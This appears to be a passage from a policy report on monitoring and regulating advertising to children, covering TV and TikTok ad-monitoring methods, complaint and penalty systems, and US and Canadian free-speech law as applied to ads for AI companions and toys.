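### Monitoring television

Monitoring has to begin before a rule takes effect so that researchers have a baseline, and later studies have to measure the same thing in the same way. The two Austrian studies each recorded 360 hours of television but classified food differently, so nobody can say how much the unhealthy share changed. California's limits on ads inside companion chatbots begin in July 2027, so researchers have less than seven months left to record a baseline.

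Two standard protocols make such comparisons easier. Researchers who follow the WHO's television protocol record typical days and avoid national holidays and large sporting competitions. *Children still exposed to high rates of unhealthy food advertising in Austria* explains that they define children's peak viewing as any time when the child audience exceeds a quarter of the day's maximum. If the child audience peaks at 200,000, every slot with more than 50,000 children counts. The protocol also includes rules to keep coding consistent, such as classifying an ad that shows several foods by the most prominent one, or by the first to appear if none stands out.

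The other protocol comes from INFORMAS, an international network of researchers who monitor food environments. A team in Ghana chose three of the country's 51 free television channels for their child viewership and recorded them for nine days, according to *What, when, and how food and beverage are advertised on Ghanian television*. Nine Asian countries agreed to use the same protocol, but the pandemic prevented them from recording at the same time, according to *Extent and Nature of Television Food and Nonalcoholic Beverage Marketing*.

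The nine-country study left out product placement and sponsorship. A drinks company that stopped buying commercials and sponsored a cartoon instead would seem to have stopped advertising. To detect such a shift, researchers have to monitor both the media a rule covers and those it doesn't. *Prioritising Indicators for Large-scale Monitoring and Assessment of Food Environments* lists seven media and settings, from television to sports sponsorship, and suggests that countries monitor at least two. Monitoring only two is realistic on a small budget, but it could miss a move to the other five.

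The people who classify the ads should be independent of the advertisers, and at least two of them should classify part of the sample separately. The percentage of ads on which they agree can mislead, because two coders who call most ads unhealthy will often agree by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

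Suppose two coders each call 80 of 100 ads unhealthy, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Chance alone would produce agreement on 68% of the ads (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

### Why online ads need other methods

Two 14-year-olds who open TikTok at the same moment see different ads, and neither can easily find an ad again after scrolling past it. A recording of one phone shows only what one person saw. A researcher who simply browses the app will mostly record ads the platform chose for an adult.

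Public ad libraries are the easiest substitute. TikTok opened one in July 2023 to comply with the European Union's Digital Services Act. It lists the ads TikTok is paid to show, but includes other commercial posts only if their creators have labelled them. For *The DSA's Blind Spot*, Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026) checked about 50 videos by 15 influencers popular with minors. Some influencers with hundreds of thousands of followers had marked paid posts only with a hashtag or a discount code, so those posts did not appear in the library. Anyone using the library to count promotions for AI companions would probably miss many influencers' posts.

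### Test accounts on TikTok

To find out what TikTok shows minors, Solarova and colleagues created pairs of automated accounts that connected from Germany in December 2025. One account in each pair gave an age of 16 or 17 and the other an age of 20 or 21. Both had the same gender and the same interest (beauty, fitness or gaming). For one day, each account searched for videos on its topic and watched, liked and saved them. It then scrolled through its feed for an hour a day for ten days, engaging only with videos on that topic.

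An AI model that reads images sorted the resulting 7,095 videos into four groups: ads someone paid TikTok to show, commercial posts that creators labelled, commercial posts without a label, and videos with no commercial purpose. The table shows how many videos fell into any of the three commercial groups.

| Interest | Minor's account | Adult's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 169 of 651 (26%) | 246 of 1,088 (23%) |
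| Fitness | 45 of 876 (5%) | 534 of 2,341 (23%) |
| Gaming | 51 of 868 (6%) | 301 of 1,271 (24%) |

The researchers then tested whether TikTok had matched these promotions to each account's interests:

profiling effect = share of an account's ads that match its interest − share of ads on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests

If 60% of the ads shown to the beauty account and 20% of those shown to the other minors were for beauty products, the profiling effect would be 40 percentage points. The researchers found no evidence of profiling among minors in the ads TikTok was paid to show. They found strong profiling in the other commercial posts, five to eight times as strong as in paid ads shown to adults, and the effect was greatest for posts without a label.

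The Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing known minors ads based on profiling, but it counts something as an ad only if the platform is paid to promote it. If an AI companion's maker gave an influencer a free subscription in return for a video, TikTok could recommend that video to the teenagers most likely to be interested without breaching the ban.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. One account, the 16-year-old interested in beauty, received 169 of the 265 promotions shown to minors. The AI model looked at only three frames from each video and agreed with human checkers on about nine in ten of the 113 videos they examined. Its mistakes could make profiling look stronger than it is, because a beauty fan's feed is already full of make-up videos, and any ordinary one that the model mistook for an unlabelled ad would count as an ad matched to the user's interest. TikTok knew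 the accounts' ages only from their dates of birth, so a 15-year-old who claimed to be 21 would probably see what the adult accounts saw.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) proposes a different test, under which a platform is presumed to profile minors unless an audit finds that they see significantly fewer personalised ads than adults do. A regulator should be wary of this test because a small audit often finds no significant difference even where one exists, so a platform could fail only because the audit was too small.

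Auditors also need to know what the law counts as profiling. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) gives the example of Alice, a 12-year-old who writes on her social network page that she likes horses. A literal reading of the law lets the platform show her ads about horses because she stated the interest herself. Solarova and colleagues disagree, because the legal definition depends on what a company does with personal data, not on how it got the data. The dispute matters for chatbots because users tell them so much about themselves directly.

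### Recordings from children's phones

Test accounts show what a platform does under controlled conditions, but not how many ads real children see. In *Finnish children's exposure to paid-for digital food advertising* (Haario, Koivurinta and colleagues, 2026), 34 children aged 12 to 16 installed an app that logged the ads on their phones for up to 15 days in 2022. It captured 17,820 ads, of which 2,316 (13%) were for food or drink. Under the WHO's nutrient model, 56% of the food and drink ads were for products that companies should not market to children and 9% were for products that they may. The researchers could not identify the product in the other 35%. Of the ads with identifiable products, 85% were for unhealthy ones.

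Sixty-eight children returned consent forms, but only half managed to use the app, which did not work on iPhones. The app also recorded only paid ads. Paid ads made up 24% of the ads children saw in an Australian study that Haario and colleagues cite, so the Finnish app may have missed about three-quarters of the ads.

The same approach could measure promotion of AI products. In a sample as large as the Finnish one, a product that accounted for one ad in a thousand would appear about 18 times. But most of those appearances might come from two or three phones, so researchers would need to sample more children to estimate an average.

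Researchers can also monitor children's exposure to marketing more cheaply. *Child and adolescent exposure to unhealthy food marketing across digital platforms* reports that Canadian researchers asked 100 children and teenagers to use their own devices during a single video call. *Estimating Young Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Marketing on Mobile Devices* describes a method for younger children, whose parents can send screenshots of the device's battery page, which shows how long a child spent on each app. Boyland cites evidence that recording 30% of a child's usual screen time is enough for a reliable estimate.

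Platforms and chatbot companies hold far more complete records than any of these studies can produce. Companies may ignore academic researchers who ask for such information, but a regulator can demand it, as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did from seven chatbot companies in 2025. According to Engle's *From Protecting Kids Online to Regulating AI Companions*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that enforcing the law against the industry first required understanding it.

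### Infant formula in Hong Kong

Since 2017, Hong Kong has had a voluntary code that, like the WHO's international code of 1981, rules out any promotion to the public of formula for children under three. Ng, Yeung and colleagues (2025) asked the five main formula companies there for two years of their digital advertising for *A Content Analysis of Digital Marketing Strategies of Formula Companies and Influencers*. The companies provided none, so the researchers collected it themselves from websites and social media.

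The researchers found at least two violations in 516 (95%) of the 543 company posts and webpages that mentioned products covered by the codes, and in all 493 posts by influencers. One person did most of the classification, but a second checked 40 items, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.77 to 0.93.

The count is high partly because the codes are strict. Any promotion of formula for babies is a violation, and offering a discount in the same ad is a second one. About three-quarters of the companies' promotional items offered an inducement such as a gift, a discount or club membership. The researchers also searched for influencers' posts using hashtags that named a company or brand, so the posts they found were likely to promote formula. They did not select posts by evidence of payment, though many posts from around the same time had similar captions.

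Ng and colleagues suggest that non-compliance was so common because the code is voluntary and has no sanctions. That is plausible, but they did not compare Hong Kong with a place that has a law, or with Hong Kong before 2017. The study does show that outsiders could find hundreds of publicly visible violations four years after the code began. Companion companies' own posts would be as easy to check, but the ads they pay platforms to show to selected users would be harder.

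### Eleven complaints in South Africa

Many codes have no regular monitoring and depend on complaints from the public. *Effectiveness of advertising complaint mechanisms in South Africa* (Mahomedy, Nzimande and Goldstein, 2026) describes how researchers in Johannesburg posed as ordinary members of the public to find out what happens to such complaints. In 2024 they noted 112 ads on billboards near schools, and on television, radio and YouTube at times when children would be watching or listening. They sent eleven complaints about nine of these ads, reporting two of them to more than one body. They took no screenshots or recordings, since most people would not have any.

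| Complaints | Sent to | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Two about alcohol billboards within 700 metres of schools | City of Johannesburg | No reply after a year and four reminders |
| Two about alcohol ads on weekend radio | Advertising Regulatory Board | Rejected, because the code allows them after midday |
| Two about fast food with sugary drinks on early-morning television | Advertising Regulatory Board | Rejected after a long delay; the broadcaster had first denied showing the ads |
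| One about AI services on YouTube | Advertising Regulatory Board | Closed, because the complainant had no link or screenshot |
| Two about alcohol ads on radio | Broadcasting Complaints Commission | Redirected to the Advertising Regulatory Board |
| Two about a radio ad promoting condoms | The broadcasting regulator, then the Complaints Commission | Redirected twice, the first time to the wrong body |

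Mahomedy and colleagues conclude that the procedure was unsatisfactory in nine of the eleven complaints and that the substantive outcome was satisfactory in none. The first figure is hard to reconcile with their summary of individual cases, which rates the procedure as satisfactory in at least four.

The second figure doesn't show how often South African complaints fail in general, because the sample is too small and the researchers chose the nine ads to test different situations. Two of the ads, for condoms and AI services, broke no rule, and the researchers deliberately sent some complaints to the wrong body. The Advertising Regulatory Board also seems to have applied its alcohol rules correctly. The researchers object that those rules allow alcohol ads on weekend afternoons, when many children are listening.

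The study shows several ways complaint systems can fail. The Board initially accepted the broadcaster's word that the fast-food ads had not run. One of the researchers' replies went into the Board's junk mail. The Board told one complainant that too much time had passed to establish which programme had surrounded an ad, although the complaint was within the 90-day limit. The Board's funders include Coca-Cola, KFC and PepsiCo. The study cannot show that this funding affected any decision, but the funding gives complainants a reason to doubt the Board's independence.

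The complaint about AI services was harmless in itself, but the reason it failed matters for chatbot advertising. The Board's procedure allows a detailed description in place of a screenshot. This may be enough to trace a television commercial, because the broadcaster can check what it showed at 6:13 am. It is much less useful on YouTube, which shows different people different ads at the same time. Google and the advertiser may be the only ones who can establish which ad the complainant saw.

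### Pre-clearance, inspection and fines

Relying on complaints costs a regulator little and can reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. But complaints arrive after people have seen the ad, and they depend on somebody objecting. A lonely teenager who likes an ad for an AI companion is unlikely to report it, and a parent may never see it.

Pre-clearance requires an independent body to approve an ad before it runs. The administrator of the American cigarette code did this in the 1960s. In Britain, the company Clearcast checks television commercials before broadcast. In 2018 it declined to clear a Christmas commercial about palm oil from the supermarket Iceland because of rules on political advertising, but millions of people watched it online. Johannesburg also requires approval for billboards, but only for their size and location, not their content.

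Pre-clearance would suit posters and television commercials for AI products. It would be harder online, where an advertiser can use AI to produce thousands of versions of an ad, and harder still if a chatbot writes the ad during a conversation. For these online ads, a regulator could instead approve a campaign's template, list of permitted claims and age settings, then check a sample of the versions users saw.

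Routine inspection doesn't depend on complaints, but inspectors have to know where to look. The Children's Advertising Review Unit has checked American media for under-13s since 1974. It found unlabelled ads in the descriptions and pinned comments of videos by the YouTuber MrBeast, according to Kelley Drye's *MrBeast Serves up a Feast of Issues for CARU*. It recommended labels because it cannot impose fines.

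Regulators have fined companies over children's data more readily than over breaches of advertising codes. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because of inadequate age checks (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). TikTok agreed in 2026 to pay $400 million to settle American claims that it illegally collected personal information from under-13s (Law360, *TikTok Inks $400M Deal With DOJ To End Kids' Privacy Suit*). The closest case on marketing itself is still California's $20 million order against R.J. Reynolds over its magazine ads.

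### The Buddy AI case

The Review Unit has already investigated Buddy AI, a tutor for under-12s in which a cartoon robot talks with the child. The product had 20 million downloads in 2024. According to BBB National Programs' *Following Children’s Advertising Review Unit Inquiry, Buddy AI Comes into Compliance* (2025), the unit opened its inquiry after routine monitoring rather than a complaint.

It found that the company had not told parents clearly what personal information the app collected, and had collected it without their verifiable consent. This broke the unit's guidelines and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that protects children under 13. The company corrected the problems during the investigation, and the unit announced no penalty.

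Inspection probably worked better here than a complaint system would have. Few parents could tell that an app lacked a legally adequate notice, and none could see how it treated other families' data. The company also changed its practices without a lawsuit. But millions of people had already downloaded the app, and another company might conclude that it can wait for an inspector before complying.

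The unit had made similar findings about KidGeni, a website where children create pictures with AI. BBB National Programs' *Children's Advertising Review Unit Finds KidGeni in Violation of COPPA* (2024) reports that the site also carried other companies' tracking tools, which collected data for advertising. KidGeni had no privacy policy when the inquiry began, and the one it then posted was incomplete. KidGeni promised to follow the unit's recommendations.

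Neither case dealt with how the company had promoted its product to children. The unit has also joined a review of ads for bassinets with an AI feature, according to Faegre Drinker's *Advertising Alert* (2026), but it is parents who buy bassinets. The unit could apply its 2024 warning about AI to an ad that presents an AI toy as a friend. MediaPost's *CARU Issues Guidance For AI Aimed At Kids* reports that the unit's later guidance on AI came from a working group of about 15 representatives of companies, including toy makers, food companies and streaming services. They know the products well, but they also have an interest in rules they can easily meet.

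### Who could see and report AI ads

A complaint system for ads for AI products would work better if the platform supplied the evidence. Every ad could have a report button that saved a copy of the ad, the time, the advertiser's name and the settings used to target the user. The platform could send these details to the regulator without the child's name. Mahomedy and colleagues likewise recommend requiring advertisers, not complainants, to keep copies of ads and produce them on request. Parents, teachers and researchers should also be able to complain about an ad they have seen only on a child's phone.

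A regulator would still need its own inspections. It could adapt the paired accounts from the TikTok study to a chatbot that shows ads. One account would give an age of 15 and the other an age of 21, and both would follow the same script, mentioning a sleepless night or asking about trainers. The regulator could then compare the ads each account was shown. To get a complete count, it would need the company's records of how many ads were shown to users the company knew or estimated to be minors.

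### Who should be liable

In the Domino's case, Google told the ASA that legal responsibility lay with the advertiser. The European ban on profiling minors puts the duty on the platform, while TikTok's policies make creators responsible for labelling their paid posts. Each approach makes sense for the part of the process that the responsible party controls. The table applies this principle to AI products.

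| Company or person | Controls | Could be liable for |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the companion or toy | The product, the ad and the intended audience | Misleading content, or a campaign aimed at minors |
| Influencer | The video and its label | Hiding a payment or gift |
| Advertising platform | Who sees the ad | Showing a restricted ad to a user it knows or estimates to be a minor |
| App store | Search results and featured apps | Promoting an app to minors despite clear signs that its age rating is wrong |
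| Developer of the underlying model | Which businesses may use the model | Supplying a children's product that its own terms rule out |

The maker should normally have the main responsibility, because it earns money from the product and decides how to sell it. But a small foreign company may ignore a regulator and have no assets in the country. Advertising platforms and app stores can still stop its ads or remove its app, so a code needs to bind them too.

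Platforms could be required only to keep ads for restricted products away from accounts they have identified as minors'. They could do this without knowing whether a toy is safe. This narrower duty avoids most of the objection to making platforms liable, which is that they can't examine every claim in millions of ads and may reject legitimate ones to be safe.

The position of the model's developer is less clear. In a letter about AI toys, the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) cited OpenAI's age limit of 13 for ChatGPT and asked why the company had agreed to work with the toy maker Mattel. OpenAI could reply that a toy maker can build a safer product than ChatGPT from the same model, and that a supplier can't supervise every customer's advertising. That defence is good if the developer has checked its customers and acts on warnings, but weak if the customer openly sells toys such as teddy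 bears.

### How large a penalty would have to be

A fine deters a company only if breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it earns. If a company gains G from an illegal campaign and a regulator has a chance p of catching it, the fine has to exceed G ÷ p. Suppose a campaign that recruits minors to a companion app earns $2 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine would have to be more than $40 million. If test accounts and company records raised the chance to 50%, anything over $4 million would be enough, so better monitoring can greatly reduce the fine needed.

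The same sum also affects companies differently depending on their size. TikTok's revenue in 2024 was about €21 billion, according to Solarova and colleagues, so its $400 million settlement amounted to about a week's revenue. A start-up with a few dozen employees might not survive a fine a tenth of that size. The Digital Services Act adjusts for this by allowing fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, which on €21 billion would be €1.26 billion. Penalties for each violation can also grow with the harm, as New York's $25,000 maximum would if courts counted every affected minor separately.

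Losing access to a market may worry a company more than a fine. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. A more proportionate order for breaching an advertising code would suspend the company's ads to minors, or keep its app out of store recommendations, until an independent check showed that it had fixed the problem. This would also work against companies too small to pay a large fine.

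Penalties against one company leave its competitors free to recruit the users it gives up. Meta's settlements with American states in August 2026 include an unusual attempt to prevent this. The settlements concern alleged harms to minors on Facebook and Instagram, not advertising codes, and could cost Meta about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), a think-tank report. Calvert (2026), in *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General over Alleged Harms*, explains that the states will not receive about $5.3 billion of this until YouTube and TikTok adopt some of the same changes and each pay about $5.3 billion. The states therefore have a strong financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. A settlement with one chatbot company could include a similar condition, but the company would pay a smaller penalty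 if its rivals refused.

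## Free speech limits on advertising bans

An advertising rule also has to withstand legal challenges. In the United States, the First Amendment bars governments from restricting free speech, and the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that it protects advertising. An American state that copied Chile's ban on unhealthy food ads from 6 am to 10 pm would have trouble defending it, because the ban keeps the ads from adults as well as children. British judges, by contrast, cannot strike down an Act of Parliament.

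The First Amendment binds governments but not companies, so a voluntary code doesn't have to pass a constitutional test. *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* (Beales, 2004) lists this as an advantage of self-regulation. Beales, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at the time, cites the alcohol industry's rule against advertising to audiences that were at least half under 21. In 1999 the FTC found that only half of the companies complied. It pressed them to improve, and by 2003 compliance was 99%, though the rule was loose.

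Browne, Biksacky and Frondorf (2015), in a law review article on advertising to children, treat politics as an obstacle separate from the Constitution. The nutrition limits that federal agencies proposed for children's food marketing in 2011 were only voluntary.

### The Central Hudson test

The test for most advertising rules comes from a dispute over electricity. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased, to save energy. One utility sued, and the US Supreme Court's *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980) set out four questions:

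1. Is the advertising truthful, and does it concern a lawful activity? If not, the government may ban it.
2. Does the government have a substantial interest in restricting it?
3. Does the restriction directly advance that interest?
4. Is the restriction no more extensive than necessary?

The utility's ads were truthful and electricity was legal. The Court accepted that saving energy was a substantial interest and that less advertising would probably reduce demand. But it struck down the ban as too broad because it also stopped utilities from promoting equipment that could save energy overall.

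Later rulings clarified that governments cannot rely on speculation that a restriction will work, but can use studies from other places as evidence. They need not choose the least restrictive option, as long as the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. In practice, the Court has often been strict. In 1996 it struck down Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices, partly because the state had no evidence that the ban significantly reduced drinking. In 2002 it rejected a ban on advertising medicines that pharmacists mix for individual patients, because the government could have tried measures that did not restrict speech.

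### Tobacco advertising near schools

The most important ruling for children's advertising is the US Supreme Court's *Lorillard Tobacco Company v. Reilly* (2001). Massachusetts issued tobacco rules in January 1999 to close gaps in the 1998 settlement, which bound companies by agreement. The rules banned outdoor advertising within 1,000 feet of a school or playground and required ads inside shops in those zones to be at least five feet above the floor. They also required shops to keep tobacco out of customers' reach.

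A federal law already prevented states from writing their own rules on cigarette advertising, so the free speech ruling on ads concerned only cigars and smokeless tobacco. The Court accepted that the outdoor ban would help reduce underage use. Studies showed that young smokers chose the most heavily advertised brands, while adults' choices were more varied and depended more on price. Smokeless tobacco companies had increased their sales tenfold in the 1970s and 1980s by targeting young men. The Court also accepted the evidence on cigars, which was newer because nobody had collected data on underage cigar use before 1996.

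The outdoor ban failed because it blocked too much advertising to adults. A circle with a radius of 1,000 feet covers about 0.11 square miles, so non-overlapping zones around nine schools or playgrounds would close off about a square mile. The companies said the ban covered 87% to 91% of Boston, Worcester and Springfield. That figure seems to include the effect of other zoning rules. The state disputed it but conceded that the ban's reach was substantial.

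The Massachusetts ban also covered small signs, ads inside a shop that were visible from the street, and even spoken statements, so a shopkeeper standing outside could not have answered a question about cigars. The state had copied the distance from a federal rule without working out its effect on the state's own cities. Five of the nine justices concluded that the state had not weighed the burden on adults carefully enough. Justice Stevens wanted to send the case back for more evidence.

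The Court also struck down the rule against placing tobacco ads lower than five feet from the floor, reasoning that some children are taller than that and the rest can look up. But it upheld the requirement to keep tobacco out of customers' reach, because that rule controlled access to the product and left shops free to advertise.

The Court also suggested that Massachusetts could have targeted large billboards, or practices that studies had shown to appeal to young people. A restriction on how ads appeal to children, such as a ban on cartoon characters, might therefore be easier to defend than one that removes every ad from an area. Britain's ban on unhealthy food posters within 100 metres of a school might also be easier to defend, since each zone covers only about a ninth of the area of those in Massachusetts.

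The American ban on broadcast cigarette ads survived a challenge in 1971, before the Supreme Court began to protect advertising as free speech. Beales doubts it would survive today. American courts have also allowed more regulation of broadcasting than of the internet, so the broadcast ban is a weak precedent for restricting chatbot ads online.

### The FTC's proposal of 1978

In April 1978 the FTC proposed three restrictions on television advertising:

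- a ban on all ads seen by a significant proportion of children too young to understand that ads are meant to sell, initially those under eight;
- a ban on ads for the foods most harmful to teeth, where children aged 8 to 11 made up a significant proportion of the audience;
- a requirement that advertisers of other sugary foods to those older children also pay for nutritional or health messages.

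The proposal attracted more than 60,000 pages of comments. Advertisers and broadcasters lobbied against it, and *The Washington Post* warned that it would make the FTC "a great national nanny". In spring 1980 Congress let the agency's funding lapse, which closed it briefly. Congress also barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for a rule on children's advertising, in this proceeding or any substantially similar one. The FTC ended the proceeding in 1981.

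No court ruled on the FTC's proposal to ban television advertising to young children, so its failure doesn't show that the First Amendment forbids such a ban. FTC staff concluded that children aged six and under could not evaluate advertising, but they could not find a workable way to restrict it. Banning ads wherever young children made up 30% of the audience would have affected one network programme, *Captain Kangaroo*. A 20% threshold would have affected 24 programmes, mostly on weekend mornings, when young children did only 13% of their viewing.

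The rule on sugary food would also have been hard to write. Tooth decay depends partly on how sticky a food is, so the FTC might have had to ban ads for raisins but allow ads for soft drinks. Nutrient profile models have since made food easier to classify, but audience-share thresholds have the same weakness today.

The FTC can still act against deceptive ads, and it judges those aimed at children by how an ordinary child would understand them. It took action over a television ad that showed a ballerina doll pirouetting unaided, which the real doll could not do. In the 1990s a toy maker paid $280,000 to settle charges that it had broken an earlier order by exaggerating how easily children could use a paint sprayer, according to an FTC speech.

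Congress can also authorise narrower restrictions. In the early 1990s, television ads urged children to phone characters such as Santa Claus and Popeye, typically at $2 for the first minute, charged to their parents' phone bill. Under a 1992 law, the FTC banned advertising such phone lines to children under 12, except for genuine educational services. Ads aimed at 12- to 17-year-olds must say that callers need a parent's permission. The rule is a useful precedent for AI companions because these companies were selling conversations with fictional characters. The FTC probably could not ban all advertising of companions to children on its own authority, but Congress could pass a similar law.

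### Quebec's ban in Canada's Supreme Court

Canada's constitution also protects advertising, but it allows reasonable limits that the government can justify. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989), a toy company challenged Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13. All five judges who decided the case agreed that the ban restricted freedom of expression, but a majority of three found the restriction justified. Researchers later linked the ban to fewer fast-food purchases.

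The majority drew on the same FTC staff report that had ended the American proceeding. The report found that young children cannot evaluate advertising, which supported Quebec's view that ads aimed at them are manipulative. The evidence was less clear for older children, but the majority thought Quebec could reasonably set the limit at 13. The Court also considered a 1986 Canadian study of the ban's effects and a survey of advertising rules in 40 countries. It allowed Quebec to use research published after the law was passed, as long as the law's purpose had not changed.

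The toy company argued that milder restrictions would have been enough. The majority agreed that milder restrictions were available but refused to make legislatures choose "the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". The American court required stricter proof that Massachusetts had limited the harm to speech to adults.

Quebec's law banned ads aimed at children, so adults lost little information, whereas the Massachusetts rules banned ads that adults had a right to see. In 1995 Canada's Supreme Court struck down a near-total ban on tobacco advertising, partly because the government had not shown that a narrower ban would be less effective. An American ban aimed only at young children would therefore be easier to defend than the Massachusetts rules, although the US Supreme Court has not ruled on one for food.

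### Three restrictions on AI advertising

The table applies the Central Hudson test to three possible measures, assuming for the second and third that the ads are truthful and that minors may legally use the product.

| | Ban on deceptive claims to minors | Ban on advertising companions to known minors | Ban on advertising companions wherever minors may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the Constitution protect the ads? | No | Yes | Yes |
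| Is the government's interest substantial? | No need to decide | Probably | Probably |
| Would the ban directly advance it? | No need to decide | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Is it narrow enough? | No need to decide | Probably | Almost certainly not |
| Likely result | Upheld | Depends on the evidence | Struck down |

The ban on deception is the safest from a free speech challenge. If a company tells an eight-year-old in an ad that a talking bear loves her, a regulator could argue that an ordinary child would believe it. "I'm always here for you" is harder to prove deceptive, since a chatbot is available at any hour. The company would call the phrase a slogan rather than a factual claim, and the regulator might need a survey of how children understood it.

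A ban on advertising AI companions to known minors would leave almost all adults free to see the ads. The main weakness in a state's defense of the ban would be the lack of evidence. Massachusetts had studies linking tobacco advertising to young people's choices, but nobody has measured how far advertising increases minors' use of AI companions or any resulting harm. Food and tobacco studies would help the state, but the advertiser could argue that a chatbot is a different kind of product. A state that measured minors' exposure to the ads before it legislated would have a much stronger case.

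Banning ads for AI companions wherever minors might see them would repeat the mistake Massachusetts made with tobacco ads. The ban would keep the ads from every adult on a website that minors also use, and would remove posters from most city streets and public transport.

### Products that minors may not use

A state can restrict an ad more freely if it proposes an illegal sale. In the tobacco case, the US Supreme Court noted that a state that bans tobacco sales to minors may also punish anyone who solicits such a sale. After January 2027, companies in New York may no longer provide minors with chatbots that simulate romantic relationships, so the same reasoning would apply to a campaign there that offered a 15-year-old an AI girlfriend. The state would not have to prove that the ads increased use.

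An offer to sell an AI toy in California will be in the same position once the state's ban begins, also in January. An ad for a toy sold legally in another state is different, because the Supreme Court decided in 1975 that Virginia could not punish a newspaper editor for advertising abortions that were legal in New York.

A company's own age limit does not reduce the First Amendment protection of its ads, because breaking that limit is not illegal. If a state lets minors use AI companions, truthful ads for those companions have the full protection of the Central Hudson test, even if Character.AI bars minors from open-ended chat. The same is true of ads for ChatGPT for Teens.

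Banning sales of a product to minors doesn't remove free speech protection from ads aimed at adults. Massachusetts already banned cigar sales to minors when the Supreme Court struck down the state's outdoor advertising rule. A law against supplying AI companions to minors must also survive in court. A ban on selling cigarettes to minors is easy to defend because selling them is conduct, but a chatbot's answers may count as speech.

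### Recent rulings on age checks and social media

American courts have disagreed about laws meant to protect minors online. Their rulings don't settle whether a state may restrict chatbot ads, but they affect how such a restriction could work.

In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check users' ages. Masnick and Gellis of the technology blog Techdirt warn that courts are extending this approach to other sites. In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its restrictions on minors' use of social media. Techdirt's commentary accuses the judges of relying on selective horror stories about harm to children. The same month, a federal judge blocked Nebraska's requirements for age verification and parental consent, according to MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026). The judge left in place a dashboard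 that lets parents monitor a minor's account.

The Texas ruling depended on the state's power to keep pornography from minors, so it would best support a chatbot law if the state also had the power to keep minors from using the chatbot. Nebraska's law controlled who could use a service. A rule that barred ads only to users already known to be minors would be easier to defend, because nobody would have to prove their age to use the service.

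A Virginia ruling could matter for California's SB 1119, which sets default limits on how long minors can use companion chatbots. In February 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked Virginia's default limit of one hour a day on social media for under-16s, without finally deciding whether the law was constitutional (Kalau, 2026). If a court blocked SB 1119's time limits on similar grounds, it could still leave the advertising rules in force, as the Nebraska judge did with the dashboard.

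Another ruling offers support for limits on targeted ads. In August 2026 a judge refused to block a California law on personalised social media feeds for minors, calling such feeds a "mirror" of users' interests rather than free speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The judge again refused to block the law in a similar answer to Meta, Google and TikTok, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

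If using a teenager's data to choose videos is not speech, using it to choose ads may not be either. California could make that argument for SB 1119's limits on targeting, but it would not justify banning the ads altogether, because ads themselves convey a message.

### Chatbot output as speech

In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, early in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that Character.AI's output was speech. The case later settled, but the argument has continued in other courts. In October 2026, the widow of a victim of an attack at Florida State University told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, in a suit claiming that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

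Barthold (2026) argues in *AI and the First Amendment* that chatbot output is speech, since otherwise the government could decide what answers AI may give. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that courts should hold companies accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. These positions are partly compatible, because a court could stop a state from suppressing political opinions in a chatbot's answers and still hold the company liable for deceiving a child.

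An ad for a chatbot is commercial speech whether or not courts fully protect the chatbot's answers. But if they do, New York's restrictions on flattery and personal opinions could face strict scrutiny, and the state would have to prove that it had a compelling reason and that no less restrictive rule would work. Regulating the product could become harder than regulating its advertising, whereas with tobacco it was easier. It is less clear which rules would apply when a chatbot begs a child to buy an upgrade, since a judge could treat the request as an ad or as part of the conversation.

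AI companies have begun to challenge state laws on free speech grounds. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people. Masnick and Gellis consider the law badly drafted and far too broad.

States can also sue the companies. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, argues that Florida's case against OpenAI could guide other plaintiffs and lawmakers, whether or not the state wins. A chatbot company could settle such a case, as the tobacco companies did in 1998, by accepting advertising limits that a court might not let a state impose by law.
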